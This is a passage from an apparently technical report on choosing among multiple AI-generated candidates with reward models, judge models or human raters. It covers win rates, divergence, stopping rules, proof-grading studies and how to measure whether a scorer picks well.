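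Jiang, Lu and Gao (2026), in *Sampling headroom is not selection gain*, tested the formula on models that generate videos of physical events, such as a ball leaving a ramp. Differences in correlation explained 63% of the variation in recovery. Predictions were off by 7 percentage points on average for new kinds of event and by about 15 for a video model left out of the fitting, so a developer who switches to a new generator should measure r again. A large N also helped little in these tests when r was low. Going from 4 to 16 candidates raised the quality of the best video by 9.2 points on the benchmark's scale, but the three scorers they tried could not reliably find the better videos.

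### The chance of beating a single answer

Standard deviations are hard to picture, so developers often report a win rate instead, which is how often the chosen answer beats one fresh answer from the same model. If the selector always picks the best of N candidates, the win rate is N/(N + 1). Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) explain this in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* by imagining N + 1 answers, with N given to the selector and one kept as the rival. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the rival wins with probability 1/(N + 1). The win rate is 80% for 4 candidates, 94% for 16 and 98.5% for 64.

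This result holds whether or not the scores follow a bell curve, as long as the model writes each answer independently and no two answers tie. When answers can tie, the win rate is at most N/(N + 1). Suppose a model can only answer "yes" or "no", with equal probability, and "yes" is better. Choosing from many candidates will almost always give a "yes", but half of the fresh answers are also "yes", so the win rate, counting a tie as half a win, never exceeds 75%.

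The formula also assumes that the judge agrees with the scorer. If people are the judges and the scorer has r = 0.5, the jointly normal model gives a win rate of about 65% with 4 candidates, 74% with 16 and 81% with 64. If a developer uses the same reward model to choose and to judge, a reported win rate of 94% for best-of-16 reflects only the number of candidates.

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) study best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring of N answers. They prove that, with a well-chosen N, it achieves the best possible win rate if the scorer and the true ranking disagree on few pairs of typical answers, under mild conditions on the generator. Earlier theory had found best-of-N suboptimal, but it measured average quality instead of wins. If N is too large, best-of-N can still favour answers that the scorer overrates.

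### How far selection moves the output

Selection changes what users see even though the model stays the same. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, expressed in nats. Each output that users receive has a ratio, which is its probability with selection divided by its probability without selection. The divergence is the average of the natural logarithms of these ratios over the outputs users receive. It is zero when users see the model's usual mix of outputs.

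The formula for best-of-N takes only a few lines to derive. An answer that scores higher than a fraction u of the model's answers becomes N × u^(N−1) times as likely to reach the user. With N = 16, the very best answers become 16 times as likely and a median answer becomes 2,048 times less likely. For the answers that win, the average of ln u is −1/N, so the average logarithm of the ratio is

ln N − (N − 1)/N

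The formula gives 0.6 nats for 4 candidates, 1.8 for 16 and 3.2 for 64. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper limit. It is close to the true divergence when the model rarely writes the same answer twice, as with letters and stories. It can be far too high for a question like "What is the capital of France?", because most candidates give the same answer and choosing among them changes little. In the yes-or-no example, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as candidates are added.

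Developers like a low divergence because it suggests that the model has kept its other abilities and habits. But the formula does not contain r, so a scorer that preferred whichever email came last alphabetically would produce the same divergence as a good scorer, without helping the tenant.

### Human raters in the same terms

The same formula applies when a few people rate the candidates directly, because their average grade also correlates imperfectly with quality. Quality here means consensus, the average grade a candidate would get from a very large group of similar raters. The calculation also needs the reliability q of a single rater, which is the correlation between two raters' grades for the same candidates.

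Treat each grade as the consensus plus the rater's own error. If grades have a variance of 1, the consensus accounts for q of it and the error for 1 − q. Averaging m raters whose errors are independent leaves the consensus part alone and shrinks the error part to (1 − q)/m. The average grade then correlates with the consensus at

√( mq / (1 + (m − 1)q) )

The fraction under the square root is the Spearman-Brown formula, which the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. When q = 0.3, the correlation is 0.55 with one rater, 0.75 with three and 0.90 with ten.

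The next table compares raters of this kind with a scorer whose r is 0.55. Gains are in standard deviations of quality.

| Who chooses | Candidates | Correlation | Expected gain | New ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rater per candidate | 16 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 16 |
| Three raters per candidate | 16 | 0.75 | 1.32 | 48 |
| Three raters per candidate | 64 | 0.75 | 1.76 | 192 |
| Scorer | 16 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0 |
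| Scorer | 64 | 0.55 | 1.29 | 0 |

This scorer is as good as one rater. With 64 candidates, it almost matches three raters who each grade 16, and it needs no new ratings. The raters' 48 ratings would cost $4.80 and take 24 minutes of labour, at $0.10 and 30 seconds each. Writing 48 extra emails of 250 tokens would cost 18 cents at $15 per million tokens, and scoring would add a little.

The values of q and r are only illustrative, and the comparison is very sensitive to r. To match the three raters' gain of 1.32, a scorer needs about 30 candidates if r = 0.65, 75 if r = 0.55, 370 if r = 0.45, and 1,300 if r = 0.40. More candidates can therefore make up for a scorer that is slightly worse than one careful person, but a weak scorer would need too many to be practical.

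The formula's assumptions are also less likely to hold when N is large. One assumption is that the scorer's errors are equally harmless among the top candidates and among the rest. But each extra email is another chance to write something the scorer badly overrates, like the false deadline in D. If such errors are common enough, a larger N stops helping or makes the choice worse, which researchers call overoptimization. Having people choose from 16 candidates depends less on this assumption than having a scorer choose from 64.

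The calculation for people has a weak point too, because it assumes raters make independent mistakes. Three raters who all trust the false deadline are no better than one. Real panels may therefore gain less than 1.32.

The same arithmetic helps to plan direct rating. Suppose a service can collect at most 48 ratings for one request. Giving three ratings to each of 16 candidates gains 1.32, as does giving two to each of 24. Giving one to each of 48 gains 1.22. Giving twelve to each of four gains only 0.94, because there are few emails to choose from, even though the ratings identify the best of them very precisely.

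### Choosing the number of candidates

Before increasing N, a developer should check that the candidates differ. The gain is proportional to σ, so choosing among sixteen near-copies achieves almost nothing, however good the scorer is. A developer can increase σ by sampling more randomly, varying the instructions or using several models, but these changes can also lower the average quality. With r = 0.5 and 16 candidates, raising σ from 1.0 to 1.3 points adds 0.26 points to the gain, so it is worthwhile only if the average quality falls by less than that.

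The cost of generation limits N because each additional candidate adds less than the one before. The fifth candidate raises the expected maximum by 0.13 standard deviations, the seventeenth by 0.03 and the sixty-fifth by 0.006. Multiplying these increases by r and σ gives the gain in points, and a developer should stop when one more candidate would cost more than its gain is worth. A better scorer or a more important decision therefore justifies a larger N.

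Sometimes scoring candidates takes longer than writing them, for instance when a slow judge model grades short answers. *Query-Centric Optimization of AI Workflows via Approximate Query Processing and Proxy Models* (2026) suggests scoring only a random sample of the candidates and stopping once the best scores stabilize. In its tests, this nearly matched the quality of scoring every candidate and cut the estimated scoring time by a factor of 1.9 to 8. A sample of 16 out of 64 candidates contains the best one only a quarter of the time, but because returns diminish, choosing from it yields 75% of the gain from choosing among all 64.

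### Deciding when to stop

Writing a fixed number of answers wastes effort when an early one is already excellent. The simplest alternative is to write answers one at a time until one scores above a threshold. Beirami and colleagues worked out what this achieves. If one answer in 16 passes the threshold, the system writes 16 on average, and the accepted answer has a win rate of 96.9% by the scorer's own judgement, compared with 94.1% for best-of-16. However, this method moves the output distribution further from the original model's, by 2.8 nats instead of 1.8.

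A sensible threshold depends on how much the scores for a request vary, which the system doesn't know in advance. The method in *BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) writes three answers, estimates the mean and spread of their scores, and then keeps writing answers and updating the estimates as long as the expected improvement outweighs the computation needed for another answer. On mathematics problems, the small model Qwen2.5-7B was right 43.0% of the time with a single answer, 55.2% with the best of 32, and 54.0% with this stopping rule, which used only 6.5 answers on average.

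Writing answers one at a time keeps the user waiting, whereas a system with enough capacity can write all 32 at once. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, deal with this by allowing at most two batches. After the first batch, the system estimates u, the fraction of the model's possible answers to this request that would score below the best one so far. A second batch of n answers is then expected to raise that fraction by

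n/(n + 1) − u + u^(n+1)/(n + 1)

To get the net gain from a batch, the system subtracts a penalty for each answer and for each second of waiting. It predicts the wait from how long the first batch took, since a server that was busy a moment ago is probably still busy. It then picks the batch size n with the largest net gain, or stops if no batch would have a positive net gain.

Suppose the penalty is 0.001 per answer and 0.004 per second, the first batch took four seconds, and a larger batch would take no longer. If the best email so far beats 85% of what the model would write, a second batch of eight has an expected improvement of 0.065 and a penalty of 0.024. A batch of 30 is better, with an expected improvement of 0.118 and a penalty of 0.046, so the system writes 30 more. If the best email already beats 97%, the penalty for any batch exceeds its expected improvement, and the tenant gets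 the email immediately. The system would also stop at 85% if the first batch had taken 40 seconds, because waiting that long again would add a penalty of 0.16, and even a perfect email would be an improvement of only 0.15.

The difficult part is estimating u from a handful of scores. Jacobson and colleagues fit a curve to the upper half of the first batch's scores, then correct its bias using a program trained on other requests. They simulated the method on 24 combinations of language model, reward model and set of requests, using stored scores for 960 answers to each request. When waiting time was not penalized, the method matched the score rank of best-of-40 with 10.1% fewer answers. Knowing u almost exactly would have reduced the number of answers by 25%, so poor estimates lost more than half of the possible saving.

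When waiting time matters, the benefit depends on whether larger batches take the server longer. In simulations with a heavy penalty for waiting and batch times proportional to batch size, the method cut the combined penalty for writing and waiting by 28%. A version that ignored how long the first batch took cut it by 10%. Neither version reduced the penalty when the server could write a batch of any size in the same time, because a second batch meant a second wait. The method hasn't yet been tried on a live server.

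No stopping rule can save much when N is small. Even an ideal rule, with answers generated one at a time and the exact value of u available, saves at most 1/2 − 1/(2N) of the answers that best-of-N would generate. That is nearly half of them for N = 40, but only one and a half of the four boiler emails.

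## How close does this come to asking people about every candidate?

We can find out by having people grade every candidate, including the one a scorer picked. Their grades show how far the pick fell short of their favourite. The quality of that favourite is called the *human ceiling*. For the boiler emails, the ceiling is B's mean grade of 8.3, and the program's pick, D, got 6.7.

Researchers rarely ask people about every candidate, because somebody has to read them all. The best studies concern mathematical proofs, where experts can agree on what counts as an error. In the most complete of these studies, a judge model achieved about three-quarters of the possible gain. There is less evidence from other fields, and it is less encouraging.

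### Sixteen proofs per problem

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* first builds a store of ratings called ProofBench. Three models each wrote one proof for each of 145 problems from six competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, for a total of 435 proofs. Experts with competition experience graded every proof from 0 to 7. For each problem, they had a reference solution and a marking scheme, which lists the steps that earn points and the mistakes that lose them.

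The researchers used these grades to choose the design of a judge model, not to train one. They compared six language models, several kinds of prompt and different ways of combining repeated grades. The choice of model mattered most, followed by the material in the prompt. OpenAI's o3 differed from the expert grade by 1.68 points on average when given only the problem and the proof, and by 0.96 when also given the reference solution and marking scheme. The final design, ProofGrader, takes the median of five o3 grades made with all of this material, which reduces the average difference to 0.93.

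The marking scheme and reference solution helped most with bad proofs that looked good. One proof of a problem from the Putnam, an undergraduate math competition, relied on an inequality that does not always hold. o3 gave the proof 1 point when it had this material, but called it essentially correct and gave it 7 points when it didn't.

To test selection, the researchers had o3 write 16 new proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025. Three experts graded all 464 proofs between them.

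| How the proof was chosen | Average expert grade (0 to 7) |
|---|---|
| o3 labels each proof correct or incorrect | 2.48 |
| ProofGrader | 4.14 |
| The experts' own grades (human ceiling) | 4.62 |

ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between the other two rows. This is not quite its recovery, which starts from a random choice instead of from a weak judge. ProofBench allows a rough estimate of the random baseline, because its 2025 problems each have one proof by o3, and those proofs averaged about 2.8. Starting from there, recovery is 74%. (The simple correct-or-incorrect judge scored below 2.8, so either it chose no better than chance or the new proofs were worse, or more strictly graded, than the old ones.)

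The average grade doesn't show how often a user would get a correct proof. Mahdavi and colleagues, who reused these proofs, count a proof as correct if it earned at least 6 points, and only 14 of the 29 problems had a proof that good. On the other 15, the best proofs averaged somewhere between 2.4 and 3.3 points, so even a perfect selector would return an incorrect proof. Newer models write much better proofs than o3, which dates from April 2025, so the share of the gain is more likely than the grades to hold for them.

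The main reason for caution is that ProofGrader used the same reference solutions and marking schemes as the experts. Nobody has a model answer to the tenant's request, and the judge did significantly worse in the selection test without the solutions and schemes. ProofGrader may also have agreed with the experts partly because it followed the same schemes. When the researchers gave o3 newly generated schemes, its average error rose from 0.96 to 1.16 with one set and 1.20 with another.

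Selection only requires the proofs to be in the right order, though, and changing the marking scheme affected the order less. Kendall's tau, which measures agreement between two rankings from −1 to 1, was 0.50 with the original schemes and 0.52 and 0.46 with the new ones. A different marking scheme may therefore reduce a selector's accuracy less than a grader's.

Two other features of the test probably helped ProofGrader. ProofBench contains exactly 29 problems from 2025, so the researchers seem to have tuned the judge on other proofs of the same problems they tested it on. The experts could also see an AI-generated judgement before grading, which may have moved their grades towards those of a judge model. However, o3 was judging its own proofs, which worked against ProofGrader. On ProofBench, the judge missed the expert grade by 1.12 points for proofs by o3 and by 0.78 for proofs by Gemini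 2.5 Pro.

### Eight proofs per problem

The Open Proof Corpus, which Dekoninck and colleagues built in four weeks, is a larger store with simpler ratings. Thirteen judges, all former olympiad contestants or national finalists, marked 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems as correct or incorrect and wrote a short reason for each verdict. About 43% of the proofs were correct.

Two judges read about a tenth of the proofs, and they agreed on 90.4% of these. A single judge is right more often than that. If each judge errs independently with probability p, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

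0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives a p of about 5%, so a human judge is right about 95% of the time. By the same reasoning, a judge model with accuracy a should match a human label with probability 0.95a + 0.05(1 − a). GPT-5 matched 90.8% of the labels, which implies an accuracy of about 95%, the same as one human judge.

The real error rate is probably above 5%, because that estimate assumes the two judges make mistakes independently. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error, but some errors are hard enough that both judges will miss them and agree on the wrong verdict.

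Dekoninck and colleagues trained the small judge model mentioned earlier on 1,733 of the labelled proofs, which raised its agreement with people by 17 points. But most of the test proofs were for school-level problems, like those in the training data. On 560 proofs of undergraduate problems, training raised agreement by only 5 points, from 72.4% to 77.0%, presumably because these proofs were less like the rated proofs it had trained on.

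For the selection test, o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, wrote eight proofs for each of 60 hard problems, and people judged all 480 proofs. A randomly chosen proof was correct 26% of the time. The same model then chose one proof per problem in four ways.

Two of these methods scored each proof separately. The model either labelled each proof correct or incorrect and returned any that passed, or graded each from 0 to 7 and returned the highest. Both raised accuracy to about 36%, and neither improved much after the fifth proof. The other two methods compared proofs in pairs. Comparing every pair reached 47%, and a knockout tournament did about 3 points worse. Both pairwise methods were still improving at eight proofs.

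The difference between 36% and 47% is only six or seven problems out of 60. Dekoninck and colleagues found a similar pattern on a larger set of 134 problems, where comparing every pair raised accuracy by 17 points. For most of the added problems, people judged only the proofs that some method had chosen, so the larger set confirms the gain but doesn't show how much more was possible.

### Why the two proof studies disagree

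Tournaments beat grading in the Open Proof Corpus, but ProofGrader beat tournaments on its own set. Mahdavi and colleagues reran the comparison on both sets in November 2025 with two other judge models and found no clear winner.

Ties may explain part of the original disagreement. A single grade from 0 to 7 can easily leave several proofs tied for the top grade, and the selector then picks among them at random. Landesberg gives an example with four candidates worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If a judge gives all four the same score, the selected candidate is worth 0.74 on average. Comparing similar proofs directly breaks such ties, but so does averaging many grades, and ProofGrader and Mahdavi and colleagues both combined several grades.

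Mahdavi and colleagues also found that adding a reference solution or marking scheme did not improve selection, and it made one of their two judges worse. If this holds, the main reason for caution about ProofGrader matters less, because a scorer without a reference solution could do as well. But the finding contradicts the ProofGrader result on the same 29 problems, and 29 problems are too few to settle the question.

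Their most worrying result came from problems that almost no candidate solves. They collected 48 proofs with serious errors for the two hardest problems from the 2025 US olympiad, and GPT-5 accepted seven of them. Neither taking the majority of five verdicts nor adding the correct solution to the prompt fixed this.

Best-of-N always selects a candidate, so when every candidate is wrong it would return a wrong proof, perhaps labelled correct. Incorrect proofs rarely include a warning. In the Open Proof Corpus, only 114 of more than 1,700 included an admission that the model could not solve the problem. A person who read every candidate could report that none of them works. Recovery does not measure this advantage of direct rating, because it assumes that the selector must choose a candidate.

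### Translations, research ideas and medical answers

*In the Blind* (2026), a study of machine translation, offers the closest comparison outside mathematics. The researchers chose among translations using MetricX, a reward model trained on people's ratings of earlier translations. The candidates came from seven families of models, two leading commercial ones and five that anyone can download. People scored the candidates for a sample of documents, which showed how good the best available choice was.

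On a scale from 0 to 100, the result was within two points of the achievable level when the metric scored a commercial model's translation higher than the best open one. It was about ten points below that level when an open model's translation scored higher.

The metric correctly gave low scores to three of the open families, but it rated another, TranslateGemma, above both commercial models. The average shortfall would not show this pattern. A developer who knew this could trust most of the metric's choices and have a person check the ones where it picked an open model.

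Many studies save money by asking people to judge only the scorers' picks. In *IdeaReward* (2026), language models wrote seven research ideas on each of 60 topics. A new reward model for research ideas and three other scorers each picked one idea per topic, and two experts compared the picks. Leaving out ties, the experts preferred the new model's pick to GPT-5.5's 63% of the time, which was not a statistically significant lead, and to an older reward model's 82% of the time. This shows which scorer to use, but the experts never saw the ideas that no scorer picked, which may have included the best one.

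In medicine, a scorer that can identify the best system may still be unreliable in its other judgements. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had medical specialists and language models judge the same pairs of answers to questions from clinical practice. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which system was best, but they ranked the other systems differently and reported more lopsided results. Even for a panel of models, the average correlation with the specialists was −0.067, which is close to zero.

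This was not a test of best-of-N, and the judge models had no stored ratings to learn from. It still gives a reason not to choose a scorer because it ranks whole systems in a plausible order. The tenant's service needs a scorer that can distinguish between four emails by the same model.

### An early example: WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) reported some of the first strong results from choosing answers with a reward model. They taught GPT-3, OpenAI's main language model at the time, to search the web and write answers with references. They trained a reward model on about 16,000 human comparisons of such answers. For each question, the best version of the system wrote 64 answers and returned the one the reward model scored highest.

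People preferred these answers 56% of the time to ones written by the project's human demonstrators, and 69% of the time to the most popular answer on the Reddit forum where the questions came from. Neither figure measures how close the reward model came to matching the result of asking people about every candidate, because the rival answers were not among the 64 candidates. Both figures depend on how well GPT-3 wrote and how much effort went into the rival answers. Nakano and colleagues note that many questions on that forum get only a few low-effort answers.

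A third comparison isolates the effect of selection. People preferred the chosen answer to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. If a person had read all 64 candidates and picked a favourite, they would prefer it to a new answer from that model 98.5% of the time, by the formula N/(N + 1) with N = 64.

In the jointly normal model from the last section, a 68% win rate with 64 candidates corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.28 between the reward model's scores and one person's judgement. Choosing by those scores would then give a little over a quarter of the gain that this person would get by picking their favourite of the 64. Some of the shortfall comes from differences between people, who agreed with each other on only 73% of comparisons.

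Selection did better than training. When Nakano and colleagues trained the writing model against the same reward model, people preferred its answers to those of the original model 58% of the time. Adding training to selection helped little.

Directly measuring how good the answers would be if people picked them from all the candidates would have taken a very long time. One careful comparison took about ten minutes, because people had to check each claim against its references. A knockout among 64 answers needs 63 comparisons, or about ten and a half hours for a single question.

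### What the human ceiling leaves out

The human ceiling is usually higher than the quality a service would get by asking people about every candidate. The same ratings determine the winner and measure its quality, so a candidate that someone has overrated is more likely to win, and the error then inflates its measured quality.

The boiler emails show the effect. Suppose the service had asked only one rater. Rater 1 would have chosen D, and raters 2 and 3 would have chosen B. These choices average 8.7 when each rater grades their own choice, and 7.3 when the other two raters grade it. A random email averages 6.5, so the gain from asking one person looks more than twice as large when raters grade their own choices.

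To calculate the effect for larger sets, again let q be the correlation between two raters' grades for the same candidates, and let single grades have a variance of 1. If one rater grades N candidates, the winner's grade is on average e_N above the mean. Only a fraction q of that lead reflects quality that other raters would recognise, so the real gain is q × e_N. With 16 candidates and q = 0.3, the ceiling's apparent gain is 1.77, and the real gain is 0.53.

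Suppose a scorer is just as good as this rater, and its errors are unrelated to the rater's. Its pick also gains 0.53. Measured against the ceiling, its recovery is 0.53/1.77, or 30%, even though replacing the rater with the scorer would not lower quality. In general, a scorer that matches one rater has a measured recovery of q. A low recovery on a matter of taste may therefore reflect how much people disagree more than how good the scorer is.

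Expert grades of proofs are more consistent. In ProofBench, two experts who graded the same proof came within a point of each other 87.5% of the time, so the ceiling of 4.62 is probably not much too high. But even rare mistakes add up over many candidates. If all eight proofs of a problem are wrong and a judge has a 5% chance of passing each one, the chance that the judge passes at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. About a third of the unsolved problems would then seem to have a correct proof. The true share may be lower, because an almost correct proof is more likely to fool a judge than a hopeless one.

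One remedy is to choose a candidate using one person's grades and measure its quality using another's. For this, two people must grade every candidate independently, and their original grades must be kept. In the ProofGrader test, two experts read half of the proofs, but when their grades differed by more than a point, they discussed the proof until they agreed. Discussion makes the final grades more accurate, but it also means they no longer provide the two independent opinions this check needs.

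The human ceiling can also be too low. No candidate can score higher than the raters' favourite, so a scorer that detects something the raters missed loses marks. If all three raters had believed the false deadline in email D and loved the letter, a program that looked up the law and chose B would have appeared to be wrong. This is already a practical problem for proofs, because GPT-5 is about as accurate as a single human judge. Mahdavi and colleagues consider the labels in the Open Proof Corpus too noisy for testing the strongest judge models.

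Cost keeps these studies small. The ProofGrader test needed 696 expert readings for 29 problems, counting the second readings. The same number of readings would have been enough to compare two scorers' picks on 348 problems. That would be a better way to decide which scorer to use, but it would not show how much worse either one does than asking people about every candidate.

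## How can one tell whether a scorer chooses well?

Developers usually score some answers that already have reference ratings and compute the correlation between the scores and the ratings, rather than having people grade every candidate. That correlation can be high even when the scorer has no ability to pick the best candidate.

Suppose the tenant also asks what a clause in the lease means, but forgets to attach the lease. All four answers are guesses, and people give them mean grades of 2, 1, 3 and 2, compared with 5.3, 8.3, 5.7 and 6.7 for the boiler emails. A judge model gives every boiler email a 7 and every lease answer a 3. Across all eight answers, its grades correlate at 0.92 with people's grades, because one request got better answers than the other. But the judge could only choose between the four emails at random, since it gave them all the same grade.

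### Separating the request from the candidate

Any candidate's score is the average score of all the candidates for that request plus a remainder, which is how far the candidate lies above or below the average. Email B's grade of 8.3 is the boiler average of 6.5 plus a remainder of 1.8. Because candidates for the same request share the same average, the one with the highest score always has the highest remainder.

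Selection therefore uses only the remainders. The number to look at is the *within-request correlation*, which is the correlation between the remainders of the scores and the remainders of the ratings. It is the r in the earlier formula for the expected gain. The ordinary correlation mixes it with something else:

overall correlation = √(b₁b₂) × r_between + √(w₁w₂) × r_within

Here b₁ is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between request averages, and b₂ is the same share for ratings. Likewise, w₁ and w₂ are the shares that come from the remainders, and r_between is the correlation between the two sets of request averages.

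Landesberg's larger run, in which GPT-5 judged answers to 5,000 requests, shows how much the two correlations can differ. Each request had four answers: two from Llama-3.3-70B, one from the same model with different standing instructions, and one from a larger Llama model.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall correlation | 0.47 |
| Within-request correlation | 0.27 |
| Recovery | 21.0% |
| Best candidate found | 31.6% (25% by chance) |

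Differences between requests made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference ratings. The formula then gives 0.77 × 0.53 + 0.22 × 0.27 = 0.41 + 0.06, where 0.53 is the value of r_between that makes the total 0.47. About an eighth of the overall correlation came from telling candidates apart, so a judge that could not tell them apart could still have reached 0.41.

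The gap between the overall and within-request correlations is smaller when answers to the same request differ more. On 512 mathematics problems with answers that were either right or wrong, 70% of the variance in correctness was among answers to the same problem. The overall correlation was 0.38, the within-request correlation was 0.30, and recovery was 30%.

Overall correlation can still help to compare judges on the same data. Ranking the five judges in Landesberg's smaller run by overall correlation gave the same order as ranking them by recovery. Within-request correlation put GPT-4.1-mini (0.47) ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 (0.42), although Sonnet had slightly higher recovery (47.7% against 43.6%). But an overall correlation of 0.47 does not mean that a judge will recover about half of the possible gain.

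### Where the reference ratings came from

Landesberg used the scores between 0 and 1 that came with the dataset as reference ratings and did not collect new human votes. The data appear to come from an earlier project described in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025). That project also used about 5,000 Chatbot Arena requests and five sources of answers, one of them deliberately unhelpful, and GPT-5 produced its reference ratings.

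If these are the same ratings, no person graded the answers, and the main experiment compared two sets of grades from the same version of GPT-5. A within-request correlation of 0.27 would then mostly reflect inconsistent grading rather than a difference between a model's grades and people's. GPT-5.2, the best of the five judges, may also have scored higher partly because it is similar to GPT-5. The experiment is good evidence that overall correlation can mislead, but weak evidence about how well any of these judges predicts human ratings.

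### Ties

GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100, but it used only about 20 different values. As a result, 67% of pairs of answers to the same request had equal scores, and for 99% of requests at least two answers shared the top score. The reference ratings tied in only 16% of pairs.

In the earlier example of four candidates worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a judge that gives all four the same score has a recovery of zero, however well that score reflects the request as a whole. If it ties only the best two for first place, its choice is worth 0.80 on average, compared with 0.74 for a random choice, so recovery is 37%.

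Adjusting the scores afterwards cannot break ties between candidates. Landesberg tried calibration, which converts a judge's scores into predictions of the reference ratings. A version that preserved the order of the scores raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average across the five judges, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points. Averaging five grades per answer cut the share of requests with a tie at the top from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, so most of the broken ties did not lead to better choices.

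Direct comparison worked much better when there were only two candidates. On 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 which answer was better cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%. In many cases the separate grades had tied although the reference ratings favoured one answer, and there the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time. GPT-5 could evidently tell many of these answers apart, even though its grades didn't show it. (Both recovery figures are somewhat too high, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer.)

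With four candidates, the benefit was less reliable. Combining the available comparisons for 3,741 requests raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but hardly any of those requests had all six possible comparisons. When Landesberg ran all six in a smaller test, recovery was lower than with separate grades.

| Judge | Requests | Recovery with separate grades | Recovery with all six comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
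| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% |

The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens. These samples are small, and GPT-5's recovery with separate grades was 79.8% here but 21.0% in the main experiment. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the tests probably differ in some other way too. Landesberg concludes that comparing helps only when the judge's verdicts are accurate enough for the task, and recommends testing with the same number of candidates as the system will use.

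### Most pairs right, wrong choice

Developers of reward models usually report ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the scorer ranks the better answer higher. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) calls it the primary measure for reward models and notes that it needs only human preference labels, not a true quality score for each answer. Ranking accuracy avoids the problem with request averages because both answers in a pair respond to the same request. But it counts every pair equally, while selection depends on which candidate the scorer ranks first.

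The same four candidates show how far the two can diverge.

| Scorer's order, best first | Pairs in the right order | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.90, 0.69, 0.68 | 5 of 6 | −27% |
| 0.90, 0.68, 0.69, 0.70 | 3 of 6 | 100% |

Over many requests, a scorer that ranks more pairs correctly will usually choose better outputs. But a small difference in ranking accuracy between two scorers is poor evidence about which one to use for selection.

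Every measure also depends on how similar the candidates are. When Landesberg added the deliberately unhelpful answers to the main test, overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, ranking accuracy on untied pairs from 67.6% to 88.2%, and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better. A tenants' service should therefore test its scorer on several emails by the model it uses, rather than on a mixture of good letters and obvious failures.

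Landesberg tried this in a pilot, with four answers from one model to each of 24 requests. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The pilot is too small to give a reliable figure, but it is closer than the main experiment to how best-of-N is usually used.

### What public tests can predict

A developer who wants a ready-made scorer can consult public benchmarks. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a scorer can pick the one right answer among four, so guessing gives 25%. About 70% of the 1,865 requests come from real users and had not been public before. The requests cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A separate set contains requests with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, a good scorer ranks every right answer above every wrong one without strongly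 preferring one right answer to another.

To see whether RewardBench 2 predicts how well a reward model chooses, Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 answers from a small language model on seven standard tests, mostly of mathematics, code, factual knowledge and following instructions. A reward model's average score on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with the average quality of its choices. This is strong evidence that the benchmark can identify poor scorers, but weaker evidence that it can separate the two best ones, because the 113 models varied widely in quality. It also doesn't show much about matters of taste, such as the tone of a letter.

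The benchmark predicted the results of training less well. Reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Some reward models with high scores produced much worse language models, because they had been built from a different model than the one being trained.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tests scorers on 49 kinds of request. It uses both pairs and longer lists of answers, and a scorer passes a list only if it ranks the winner above every loser. GPT-4o got 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs right but only 63.9% of the lists. That drop is about what one would expect if each list had two losers and mistakes were independent, which would give 66% (0.815²).

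Zhou and colleagues also had reward models choose among five answers to requests from other benchmarks. Reward models that ranked higher on RMB tended to choose better, and results on its lists generally predicted this better than results on its pairs. GPT-4 supplied RMB's labels, and people agreed with them only 75% of the time on helpfulness and 78% on harmlessness.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, which contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena. It also contains 2,555 problems, each with 32 answers from the same model, and a program can mark each answer right or wrong. A developer can use these answers to plot how often the scorer's choice is right as the number of candidates grows from 1 to 32, and compare this with how often at least one candidate is right.

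Frick and colleagues checked their benchmark against the results of training with reward models, but not against the results of using them to select outputs. They used nine reward models to train copies of the same language model, then collected 12,190 votes from people comparing the trained models. The benchmark's scores had a correlation of 0.77 with these votes, and ranking accuracy on human choices was the best predictor.

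How well a scorer ranked whole language models predicted almost nothing about how well it chose between individual answers. One panel of judge models ranked 20 language models almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but got only 68.6% of individual pairs of answers right. Its ranking could still be accurate because errors on single answers mostly cancel out when averaged over hundreds of them.

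Both teams also examined the original RewardBench, which Wang and colleagues used to compare ways of training reward models. Zhou and colleagues found that it poorly predicted how well a scorer selects outputs. Frick and colleagues found that, among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce language models that people liked less. So a lead of one or two points on RewardBench is not a good reason to choose a scorer.

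None of these three newer benchmarks has been checked by asking people to judge what scorers select from many candidates.

### Why a scorer should not grade its own choices

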